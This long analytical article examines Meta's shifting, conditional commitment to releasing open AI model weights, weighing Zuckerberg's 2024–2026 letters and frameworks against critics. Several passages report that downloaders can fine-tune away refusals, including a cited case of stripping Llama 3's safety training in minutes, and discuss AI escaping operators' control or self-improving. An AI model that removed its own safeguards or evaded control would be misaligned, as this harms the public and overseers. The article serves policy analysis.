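# Meta's conditional commitment to open weights and its stated limits for superintelligent models

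## What open weights are and how Meta came to release them

Meta Platforms, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large AI models and has published several of them for anyone to download. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that AI released in this way would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, in a second open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta has also published risk frameworks that set out when it may release a model. Its support for openness is therefore conditional, and it reserves the right to withhold its most capable systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private, as Fortune (2026) noted, and Meta first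 set itself apart from them by embracing openness.

### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function computes. They begin as random values, and during training a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the model's predictions come closer to the text in an enormous collection. Almost everything the finished model can do depends on the weights, and the software that runs the model is small by comparison. A commenter on *Zuckerberg* (2024), the Linux news site LWN's notice of the July 2024 letter, put that software at about a thousand lines of C code.

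A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers set during its training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which about 42 billion are active at any one step. At one byte per weight, the file is roughly 816 gigabytes, so two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. Meta advertises this setup for use at home, without a data centre.

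Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machine, with no account and no connection to Meta. They can also rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model.

They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The model can already use language and reason in general, so the extra training only has to adjust it and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code.

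The same technique can remove refusals. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it usually does so because its developer trained it on examples of declining. That training changed the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of chemistry, so the developer cannot release the weights and keep control of the refusals. Anyone able to continue the training can train the model to stop refusing. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, Meta says that for closed deployments it considers attackers who can only send the model cleverly worded requests, while for open-weight releases it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. Meta's testers may themselves fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would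 be public, but a downloader can retrain those weights too, and in the same announcement Meta points developers to a tool for doing so.

### What the developer gives up

The alternative is a closed release, in which the weights stay private and people reach the model only through the developer's own products or a paid interface. Every request passes through computers that the developer controls. Meta's 2026 framework lists safeguards for such settings, including classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, strict limits on the number of requests, identity checks, logging and monitoring for abuse. The developer can also cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack. Some closed services sell fine-tuning, but the training runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it.

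None of this binds a person who runs the weights at home. Meta cannot see that person's requests, so it cannot monitor how they use the model. A hosting company may monitor its own customers, but people can run the weights without one. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) listed better methods for monitoring open models after release among the problems that still needed research.

If Meta finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can replace the model for every user at once. With open weights, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, and those who want the flaw will keep the old file.

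Meta also cannot recall the weights. It can delete the download page, but people who already have copies can keep them and make more. A licence can forbid certain uses, and Meta can sue over a breach if it learns of one and can find the person responsible, but the licence cannot stop the model from running. People who have the weights can also apply tools and training methods that did not exist when Meta tested the model, so a release decision has to hold up against techniques that have not been invented yet.

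Meta can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. If it later decides to stop releasing weights, that decision can therefore affect only models it has not yet released.

Meta's 2025 framework distinguished three kinds of release: deployment inside the company or its products, release to a limited set of trusted partners, and full release. The 2026 framework lists five, with separate entries for internal use by staff and for trials on a small percentage of users. In the 2026 framework, Meta also commits to updating a model's published risk report when a change in circumstances materially alters the earlier assessment, and gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example.

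### Why "open source" is a disputed label

Meta usually calls its published models open source. The phrase comes from software, where source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a runnable program. Anyone who has the source code can see how the program works, change it and build it again. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that looks after the term, issued a definition for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that users be free to use, study, share and modify a system, and that developers disclose information about the training data. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Meta's Llama models did not qualify.

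One objection to Meta's usage is that the company doesn't release its training data. A commenter under *Zuckerberg* compared the weights to a runnable program and the training data to its source code. On that view, Meta gives away a finished product that people can use and alter, but withholds what they would need to rebuild it or find out why it behaves as it does. The European Open Source AI Index, a public register that grades models on openness, found no documentation of the data behind Llama 3.1, Meta's largest release of 2024.

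Llama's licence also conflicts with the OSI's definition of open source, which allows no limits on who may use the software or for what. The licence, which Meta wrote itself, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a clause that affected only its largest competitors. It also ruled out military applications, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. The OSI calls it "openwashing" to describe such systems as open source.

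LWN wrote in July 2024 that Llama's claim to be open source was "debatable at best", though it was more open than many of the alternatives. That seems fair. For catastrophic misuse, though, the published weights matter more than the label, since someone who means harm doesn't need the training data and has little reason to respect a licence. The missing data matters more to Meta's claim that openness lets outsiders check its models, because outsiders can test a model's behaviour without being able to trace it to what the model learned from. Meta's vocabulary has lately shifted a little. Zuckerberg still wrote of "open source" models in August 2026, but two months later Meta called Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model and released it under a licence with limited commercial terms.

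### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta at first restricted access to its weights. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Academics, government bodies and laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. Meta asked hosting sites to take down copies, but the files kept spreading. That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how the company had weighed the risks. By then, researchers at Stanford University had spent less than 600 dollars fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions.

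The leak shows why recalling weights fails, and it happened to a release that Meta had meant to restrict. Meta responded by making its next model more widely available. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that permitted most commercial use, so businesses could build products on it without paying. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, at first in two smaller sizes. On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, about six times as many as the largest model of the year before. Meta presented it as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones.

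Zuckerberg's letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" came out the same day. Meta had already released a series of models, and the letter made open release its stated position. That week, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) described him as an unexpected convert at odds with OpenAI and Google.

### Superintelligence without a measure

Zuckerberg later made an exception to this position for superintelligence. The word commonly means AI that exceeds human intelligence, and TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) explained it in roughly that way. Meta has not defined it more precisely. In Meta's 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and described it by its benefits, saying that a personal superintelligence would help people reach their goals, create things and be better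 friends. In his August 2026 letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote of "superintelligence beyond human capacity". PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 55 uses of the word in that letter's roughly 6,500 words. Neither letter names a test that a system would have to pass to count as superintelligent. A news report had already criticized the lack of a definition in its headline, *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined “superintelligence”*.

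Product announcements are similarly loose. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (October 2026) presented a new model as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". Meta reported results on coding, memory and office tasks, but did not say how much progress toward personal superintelligence the model represented or how much remained.

The glossary of Meta's 2026 framework defines "Frontier AI", the class of models that the framework covers. A model counts if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or if it is likely to be more capable than existing models in one of the areas where Meta sees a risk of catastrophe. The glossary doesn't define superintelligence, although Meta opens the document by saying that it wants to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. So nobody can tell from the word alone whether a given model falls under the caution Meta expressed in 2025. If Meta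 has bound itself to a limit, that limit must be in the framework's risk thresholds.

"Superintelligence for everyone" is also not a promise of open weights, because Meta could offer a superintelligent assistant to billions of people through its own apps without ever publishing the weights. Zuckerberg's plan in the 2026 letter relies heavily on that approach, with free and paid agents running on Meta's services. He also mentions open models, but promises only to resume releasing "some".

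### The documents

Meta set out its policy in three letters by Zuckerberg and a framework that it has revised and renamed:

- **23 July 2024:** "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", the 2024 letter, in which Zuckerberg makes the case for open release.
- **3 February 2025:** the *Frontier AI Framework*, the 2025 framework, in which Meta first ties release to ratings of catastrophic risk.
- **30 July 2025:** "Personal Superintelligence", the 2025 letter, with the sentence about being careful.
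- **7 April 2026:** the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 framework, which Meta announced as a more rigorous update of the first.
- **10 August 2026:** "The Future is for Everyone", the 2026 letter, in which Zuckerberg argues for spreading superintelligence widely and promises new open models.
- **15 October 2026:** the release notice for Muse Spark Open, in which Meta cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the latest name in the series.

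Do these texts set a rule for withholding weights later, or do they only reserve the option? With a rule, Meta would have fixed in advance what it will measure and which result keeps the weights private, so outsiders could catch it breaking its word. If Meta has only reserved the option, it decides model by model and may cite safety when it withholds one.

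## The 2024 case for open release

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open release was good for developers, Meta and the world. He was writing in support of Llama 3.1, which even some of his harshest critics thought safe enough to publish. His reasons for publishing that model may not apply to a far more capable one, so it matters which of his premises would still hold as models improve.

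The letter was also politically useful. A California bill, SB 1047, and a federal one, the ENFORCE Act, would have limited the kinds of systems that companies could release openly. The day after the letter appeared, Time called it "a deft political move".

### The Linux analogy

Zuckerberg begins with Unix, a family of operating systems that large computer companies once developed separately, each keeping its source code private. Linux, whose code anyone could read and change, was at first the cheaper and more adaptable choice. He says it then became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals, and it now runs most cloud servers and phones. He expects AI to follow the same path, with Llama in the role of Linux.

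John Gruber (2024), who writes about Apple and the technology industry, wasn't sure the analogy was good. He suggested a comparison with programming languages instead, where dozens of open projects coexist and none dominates. The comparison still supports openness, because he sees little reason to rely on a closed model if no developer can keep a technical lead, but it doesn't give Llama a special place.

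Nathan Lambert agreed with much of the letter, but in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem* (2024), he wrote that an operating system can grow out of many small contributions, while a language model needs centralised development and slower releases. He put the cost of Llama 3 at somewhat more than $100 million and thought shareholders might start to react at $1 billion. Volunteers can keep Linux going if a sponsor leaves, but they could not pay for the next Llama. Capability affects this part of the analogy only indirectly, through the cost of training.

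The analogy with Linux also concerns safety, where a model's capability matters directly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a long rebuttal, *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), that Linux gets safer because its users' interests line up. A flaw mostly hurts the person running the software, who wants it fixed and can fix it afterwards. But someone running an AI model may want it to be unsafe, or may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. This difference hardly matters while the model can do little damage.

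### What developers and Meta gain

Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to fine-tune models on their own data and to distil them, which means using a large model's outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. He said they also want to keep sensitive data on their own machines and to avoid depending on a supplier that can alter its model, change its terms or cut them off. They want low costs too, and he wrote that running the largest Llama 3.1 on one's own hardware cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

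The cost claim drew the most ridicule. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that the saving required millions of dollars in hardware, a dedicated engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock. According to Lambert, companies that hosted the model for others charged between 3 and 9 dollars per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with 5 dollars for GPT-4o, though he expected users with their own hardware to run it for much less.

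The benefits to developers also grow as models improve, because control over a more capable tool is worth more. But most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital that wants to keep its records in-house can use an open model some way behind the best, and Mowshowitz expected most people to fine-tune the smaller Llamas anyway. The developer argument is a good reason to have strong open models, and it would still hold under a rule that kept the most dangerous ones closed.

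Zuckerberg describes building services under Apple's rules for iPhone apps as a formative experience, and he complains about Apple's fees and the products it blocked. Meta's own first reason for open release is that he doesn't want a rival's AI model to put the company in the same position. Gruber asked which innovations Apple had actually blocked, and why Meta hadn't shipped them on Android, which is more open. Even if the grievance is exaggerated, a company that builds AI into all its products has reason to fear depending on a competitor.

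Zuckerberg gives three reasons for Meta to release its models openly. First, Llama needs outsiders to build tools and hardware support around it, which they won't do if only Meta uses it. Second, competition is close enough that publishing any one model does not give away a massive advantage. Third, selling access to models "isn't our business model", so a free release doesn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would a closed provider's.

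Pablo Chavez, a former public policy executive at Google Cloud, drew the same contrast when he compared the letter with an essay that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that month. OpenAI sells models and has to protect them, while Meta mainly uses them to improve other products. Lambert said Meta was commoditising its complements, since a company gains when the things its main product relies on become cheap. The newsletter Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* (2024) said Meta also had an unspoken motive, to weaken OpenAI by giving away what OpenAI sells.

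Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was contradicting himself by claiming both that rivals' models are so good that Llama gives Meta no real advantage and that Meta must spend so much to build it. The two claims are compatible if the rivals' models are good but closed, because Meta would then have alternatives but control none of them. The claim that Llama gives Meta no real advantage holds only while other developers have models about as good. If Meta trained a system well ahead of everyone else's, publishing it would give away the kind of advantage that Zuckerberg said was not at stake.

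The premise about selling access depends on Meta's business, not the model's capability, and was never quite as simple as it sounded. The Daily Star reported in March 2025 that a court filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit, showed Meta taking a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama. *Why Meta is selling AI models now* (Heath, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Meta was selling access to its models directly. A company that charges for a model can lose customers by also giving it away, so this reason for openness weakens even if the models are perfectly safe.

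### Unintentional harm and many pairs of eyes

In his safety argument, Zuckerberg divides harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running a system did not mean to cause. His examples range from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues some goal to humanity's detriment, and he includes most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" in this category. Intentional harm occurs when someone uses a model to do damage.

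Zuckerberg thinks open models should be significantly less likely to cause unintentional harm because outsiders can examine them. He writes that open-source software has historically been more secure for this reason. When a user finds a flaw in such software, someone writes a fix and other users adopt it. The same process works for models if the flaw is found before it does serious damage and the people running the model want the fix.

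Bad health advice meets both conditions, but a model that escaped its operators' control might meet neither, because its first serious failure could leave no time for a correction. Platformer similarly found the argument sound for the models of 2024 but less clearly so for software able to "reason, scheme, and execute complex plans".

Mowshowitz also objected that some harms are neither deliberate nor accidental. Companies under competitive pressure might each have sensible reasons to give AI agents more and more authority and take people out of decisions. Inspecting the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would come from how everyone was using the model. Open release would also remove one way to slow the process down.

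Lambert gave the better defence of scrutiny. He wanted scientists, regulators and other communities to have models at or near the state of the art so that they could see where the technology was heading and respond quickly to threats. Openness would then provide early warning, which is more plausible than expecting outsiders to repair every fault. But this argument also assumes that danger arrives gradually. If one generation of models is harmless and the next is not, people will discover the danger only after they have downloaded the harmful model.

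### Intentional harm and the comparison with a web search

Zuckerberg needs a different argument for misuse, because a person who wants to do harm will not report faults. He notes that models learn from information already on the internet, and writes that the first question is whether a model can facilitate more harm than information someone could quickly find through Google. This question tests uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

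Zuckerberg's comparison between a model and a search engine is a reasonable way to judge the risk of release. If a model only repeats a page that anyone can find, withholding the model protects nobody. But the result depends on how capable the model is. A search engine returns documents, and the reader still has to understand them, notice what is missing and work out why an attempt failed. A model that can do those things for a novice supplies skill as well as information, even if every fact it uses was public. Once this uplift is large, the comparison counts against release. Zuckerberg calls it a starting point and doesn't say how much uplift would be too much.

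Meta reported that Llama 3.1 gave no significant uplift for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence for it. He thought the model was more than 99 per cent likely to be safe enough, based on what people already knew about models of that class. He argued that Meta's tests would count for much less unless the testers had a version without refusals and could fine-tune it and add tools, since an attacker would have the same access.

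Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said his team had stripped the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in minutes, for 50 cents. He noted that most real attacks using language models had so far relied on GPT-4, because attackers also prefer the better model. He thought the new Llama might be the first open model good enough to change that.

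Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied that he respected the concern and that Meta had published its security tests and a paper on the results. Others in the exchange asked what was wrong with removing the refusals, given that open models had not yet had any meaningful bad consequences. That was a fair point about the models of 2024, whose uplift was small, but nobody in the exchange offered a reason to expect uplift to stay small.

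### Stronger institutions against weaker attackers

Zuckerberg accepts that individuals may at some point use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information, and he says the balance of power will then be critical to safety. He would rather live in a world with widely deployed AI, "so that larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". If everyone has models of a similar generation, he reasons, governments and large institutions will prevail because they have more computing power. He cites Meta, whose AI systems find and stop abuse by people with weaker ones.

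Of all the premises in the letter, this one matters most for superintelligence, because it is the only one that Zuckerberg offers for models that really can help individuals to cause new kinds of harm. It needs more than a difference in resources. Suppose that stopping an attack takes *k* times as much computing power as mounting it. A defender with *D* units of computing power can stop an attacker with *A* units only if

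*D* > *k* × *A*.

Zuckerberg gives a reason to think that defenders will have far more resources than attackers, but no reason to think that the advantage they need is small. A defender with a thousand times the attacker's resources wins if defense requires 10 times as much as attack, but loses if it requires 10,000 times as much.

Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, made this objection to Time. He said that an attacker has to succeed only once but a defender has to succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people. Computing power doesn't help much with that delay, because a government that designs a vaccine quickly still has to test, manufacture and distribute it.

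Mowshowitz criticized the example of Meta's social networks. He argued that Meta can police them because its tools are better than the attackers', and that publishing the best models gives that advantage away. Meta also owns the networks it defends and can remove an account or a post, while no one has similar control over a water supply or a city's air. Mowshowitz's objection is hard to answer because governments and large companies could also use advanced closed models for defence, and could have them before attackers did.

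Zuckerberg saw a danger in closed release too. He wrote in the letter that openness would keep power from concentrating "in the hands of a small number of companies". But his argument also relies on large actors behaving well. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that authoritarian states would probably repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-powered attacks threatened poorer countries with young institutions far more than they threatened Silicon Valley. Those countries lack the surplus computing power that Zuckerberg's argument depends on.

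Zuckerberg continued to reason this way. After his August 2026 letter, Platformer criticised him for treating AI safety as a question of how power is distributed rather than whether people can control the systems they build.

### China and stolen weights

Better-resourced defenders are no help against an adversary with resources of its own, such as China. Zuckerberg argues that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, would not keep them out of China's hands. He says that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from having the security to prevent a theft. In his view, closing the models would therefore leave them with a few large companies and America's rivals, while universities and small businesses went without.

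Miotti objected that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, argued that a state that steals a model keeps it secret and exploits it, whereas publication gives the model to everyone, including criminals and small groups that could never have stolen it. Heim also thought theft preventable, because weights run to hundreds of gigabytes and a company is more likely to notice them leaving its network than a short piece of code or an idea. Arthur Breitman pointed out that China had failed to copy several important military technologies, giving the design of nuclear submarine propellers as an example. He also had no doubt that China could build a model like Llama 3.1 by itself.

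Chavez noticed that Zuckerberg and Altman disagreed mainly about whether the theft could be stopped. Altman thought the United States and its allies could still protect their AI infrastructure, while Zuckerberg assumed the spies were already inside and the best course was to keep moving faster. Neither man discussed China's own AI developers, although China already appeared to have a sizeable open-source community.

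How easily someone can steal a model's weights depends on the company's security, not on what the model can do. But the harm from publishing weights on Zuckerberg's premise that they will be stolen anyway does depend on capability. If a model provides little uplift, it hardly matters whether one foreign government has it or the whole world does. If it could help a novice make a weapon, that difference accounts for most of the risk. Mowshowitz took the point further, arguing that if Zuckerberg is right that secrets can't be kept, any dangerous model a company builds will end up in the wrong hands, so the time to stop is before anyone trains it.

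### Whether the letter makes an exception

The letter made no exception for more capable models. Zuckerberg named no ability or test result that would lead Meta to withhold one. He wrote that Meta tested its models to find out whether they could cause meaningful harm and aimed to reduce the risks before release, but he didn't say what Meta would do if it could not reduce them enough. He expected later Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, and wrote that Llama had to be "open generation after generation" to become the standard.

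Mowshowitz read this as a pledge to go ahead with open release whatever the circumstances, and contrasted it with Zuckerberg's earlier statements, when he had sounded willing to withhold some models. That reading goes a little too far, since Zuckerberg doesn't promise to release every future model. Mowshowitz was also wrong to write that the letter doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg mentions it briefly and answers with the argument about scrutiny.

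A more telling complaint is that Zuckerberg compares a world with open models to "a world of only closed models", which few of his critics were asking for. Mowshowitz had no objection to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and thought the largest one acceptable, but he wanted a limit on how capable an open model could be at any given time. Lambert, who defended the letter, opposed restrictions only until people could measure near-catastrophic risks. Zuckerberg could have adopted either position and kept nearly everything he wrote about developers, costs and dependence on rivals.

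In his 2024 argument about the balance of power, Zuckerberg says that AI should be deployed more widely when individuals can use it to create new harms. If that is right, growing danger is a reason to keep publishing models. A year later, he wrote that superintelligence would require care about what Meta released. The 2024 letter did not imply this condition, because its argument about dangerous models favors continued release.

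## What Meta's leaders have said about withholding the most capable models

In April 2024, three months before the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta might keep a model closed. In the interview, *Mark Zuckerberg* (Dwarkesh Podcast), which took place as Meta released the first Llama 3 models, he discussed this exception at greater length than in any of his three letters.

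### "Some qualitative change"

Zuckerberg raised the subject himself, saying that nobody should be dogmatic about how to develop AI and that Meta would look at each release. He strongly favoured open source but had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would not open a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that opening it would be irresponsible.

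When Patel asked what kind of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He said the question was more about what Meta would be unable to mitigate afterwards than about how a model behaved. He compared the problem with social media, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built AI systems to detect them. He expected a similar list to develop for AI models.

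This test works well for a service that Meta runs, since Meta can take down a harmful post. Patel pointed out that other people can undo safety training when the weights are open. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that people acting in bad faith would be a problem. He didn't draw the conclusion, but if safety training does not survive release, Meta cannot rely on it to mitigate any dangerous ability in an open model, and the decision whether to release the model has to depend mostly on what it can do.

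Zuckerberg talked instead about the danger of one institution having much stronger AI than everyone else. He said that someone who travelled back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, could break into almost any system, and that a very intelligent AI might be like that person. He proposed spreading AI widely so that banks, hospitals and governments could all strengthen their systems together.

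When Patel asked whether bioweapons worked the same way, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure everything did. He suggested keeping certain knowledge out of a model's training, which is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. He accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could pose a risk if nobody else had AI to counter it. Patel then asked about a model that deceived its developers, and Zuckerberg talked mostly about factual errors and people using AI to spread misinformation. He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models openly for the foreseeable future.

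Patel wanted Meta to write down in advance which concrete finding would rule out open release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point "on the existential risk side". He said Meta was concentrating on harms such as violence and fraud, which he expected to matter most for the current models and perhaps for the next two generations. Meta published its first framework ten months later.

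Zuckerberg also described a commercial exception in the interview. Patel asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion and was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He said that if outsiders found ways to run Meta's models 10 per cent more cheaply, the company could save billions. But if the model became "more of the product itself", publishing it would be a harder decision, because Meta would be giving away what it sold. He didn't think Meta had reached that point. He also said investors assumed that openness must be temporary and that Meta would later make its models proprietary. He thought they had failed to see how openness could be profitable.

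Zuckerberg said that "we" would decide whether a release was responsible, which in practice could mean that he would decide. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, recalled in Fortune (2024) that before Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg spoke to people who supported open source, people who opposed it and people in between. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in the same article that Zuckerberg made the final decision himself.

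### Care, size and competitors

Zuckerberg repeated the exception on 30 July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". He then returned to the goal of empowering people as much as possible.

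Zuckerberg didn't name the concerns or say that being careful would mean keeping weights private. Meta could publish every model after a check, or publish none, and still claim to have been careful. The main difference from April 2024, when he said Meta would hold back if a qualitative change occurred, is that he no longer treated the problem as hypothetical. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would bring new dangers.

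Later that day, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's view of open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought larger returns on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg said he didn't think it had "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to continue doing both while remaining a leader in open source.

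He then gave two practical reasons for holding models back. Some models were becoming so large that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", so Meta would have to consider whether sharing them was useful or was "really just primarily helping competitors". After that, he mentioned the "whole different set of safety concerns" that would come with real superintelligence and referred listeners to that morning's letter.

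Size alone is a weak reason to withhold a model. Few people own the hardware for a very large model, but hosting companies can run one for their customers, as they did with the largest Llama 3.1, and developers can distil it into something smaller. Other AI laboratories are best placed to exploit a very large model, so the objection about size is largely about competitors. That reverses a premise of the 2024 letter, in which Zuckerberg said that opening any one model would not give away a massive advantage. Meta's spending had also grown, with capital expenditure expected to be between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg ended his answer by saying that this investment had to produce the best products for Meta's users.

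On the same call, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". This is slightly more definite than the usual description, but it still provides no way to measure a model. The threshold is also very high. A model might help a novice grow a pathogen while remaining worse than people at many other tasks, so if Meta became cautious only at superintelligence, it could already have released something dangerous. Zuckerberg spoke of *approaching* superintelligence, which would allow Meta to start earlier, but he didn't say how much earlier.

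Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared Zuckerberg's new position with his 2024 letter and concluded that he seemed to be preparing for a much less open future. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* dismissed most of the 2025 letter as lacking vision but called its sentence about being careful the one "glimmer of foresight". Zuckerberg was right that he had never promised to release everything, but he understated the change, because the 2024 letter had presented new dangers as a reason to deploy AI more widely.

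### The 2026 case for spreading superintelligence

Zuckerberg's third letter, which Meta published on 10 August 2026, is much longer and puts far more weight on distribution. Heath (2026) reported that Zuckerberg chose to publish it then because Meta believed it was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values before those models arrived. In 2024 he had defended the release of a model that most critics thought safe, but the new letter was about systems more capable than anything Meta had shipped.

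He rejects what he describes as the conventional view, that researchers who take enough time can produce a single benevolent superintelligence. People disagree about what is good, he argues, so any one system would have to rank some people's values above others'. He therefore proposes treating each risk from AI as a matter of balancing power, as competing interests check one another in a democracy.

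He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone did, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to secure every system.

These examples are plausible, but they depend on features that other dangers lack. Opposing lawyers argue under the same rules before a judge, so equal skill on both sides tends to cancel out. In computer security, the tool that finds a flaw can often help repair it. But having the same AI as someone who releases a pathogen doesn't make anyone immune. Conflicting values aren't the obstacle in that case either, since almost everyone wants to avoid a pandemic.

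Zuckerberg attacks closed development most directly when he discusses humanity losing control of AI. He accepts that releasing capable models carries risks, but writes that "the most dangerous scenario" would be one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He says this would put them on the way to a single superintelligence that no other system could check, however responsibly they explained the decision. He wants many people and businesses to have agents with different aims, and several laboratories to build models with different values.

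Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. He considers an agent aligned if it shares the goals of its user, not those of the company that made it, within "important legal and safety boundaries". He reasons that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so if billions of people use such agents and scrutinise them, alignment must have been solved. But wide use would mainly show that the agents do ordinary tasks well, and would reveal little about how they behave in rare situations. An agent that serves someone who wants to hurt others is also more dangerous than one that resists, and anyone with the weights can train away the boundaries meant to prevent such harm.

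He finds self-improving AI the hardest problem. He writes that a system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. It could then overtake everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers, and any laboratory that didn't pursue self-improvement would fall behind. He proposes that companies give self-improvement enough computing power to remain competitive and reserve the significant majority for their users' goals.

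### Conditions on release in the 2026 letter

In 2026, Zuckerberg still calls for care, but now about imposing restrictions. He writes that limiting the capabilities available to individuals leads towards centralisation, so "we should be extremely careful about this", and that people should face restrictions only "when truly required". He warns that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's leadership.

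He does accept that laboratories should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models and adjust their strategy if "harmful examples emerge". He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. Lack of skill could equally explain this, and a capable model supplies skill. Waiting for harmful examples also makes little sense for open weights, since Meta could apply the lesson only to later models.

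He also writes that if American laboratories get more than a few months ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". If the lead is short, a month's delay might make things worse. The time available for safety work would therefore depend partly on foreign competitors' progress, even though a close rival does not make Meta's model any less dangerous.

Zuckerberg also wants labs to give the government intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Government engineers could use them to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. He suggests that the government may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems", and says that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than attackers.

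In these brief remarks, Zuckerberg makes an important concession to Mowshowitz, who objected in 2024 that publishing the best models would eliminate the defenders' lead. Zuckerberg now wants defenders to have a lead, which requires giving them the strongest models before the public. He also insists that government access should not meaningfully delay public release, so the lead he has in mind must be short.

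He asks laboratories to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. Meta couldn't do this when people run downloaded weights or use the "fully private mode" that Zuckerberg promises for personal agents.

For self-improving systems, he says that "any indication of harmful behavior" should lead the laboratories to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". This is the lowest threshold for action in the letter. He doesn't say how they should adjust, or what Meta would do if its competitors declined to coordinate.

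He promises that Meta will soon resume releasing "some" open-source models. He also writes that neither he nor anyone else should make decisions about superintelligence alone, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. In the three letters, he gives no one else outside Meta's management a formal part in the decision.

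### The critics and Zuckerberg's replies

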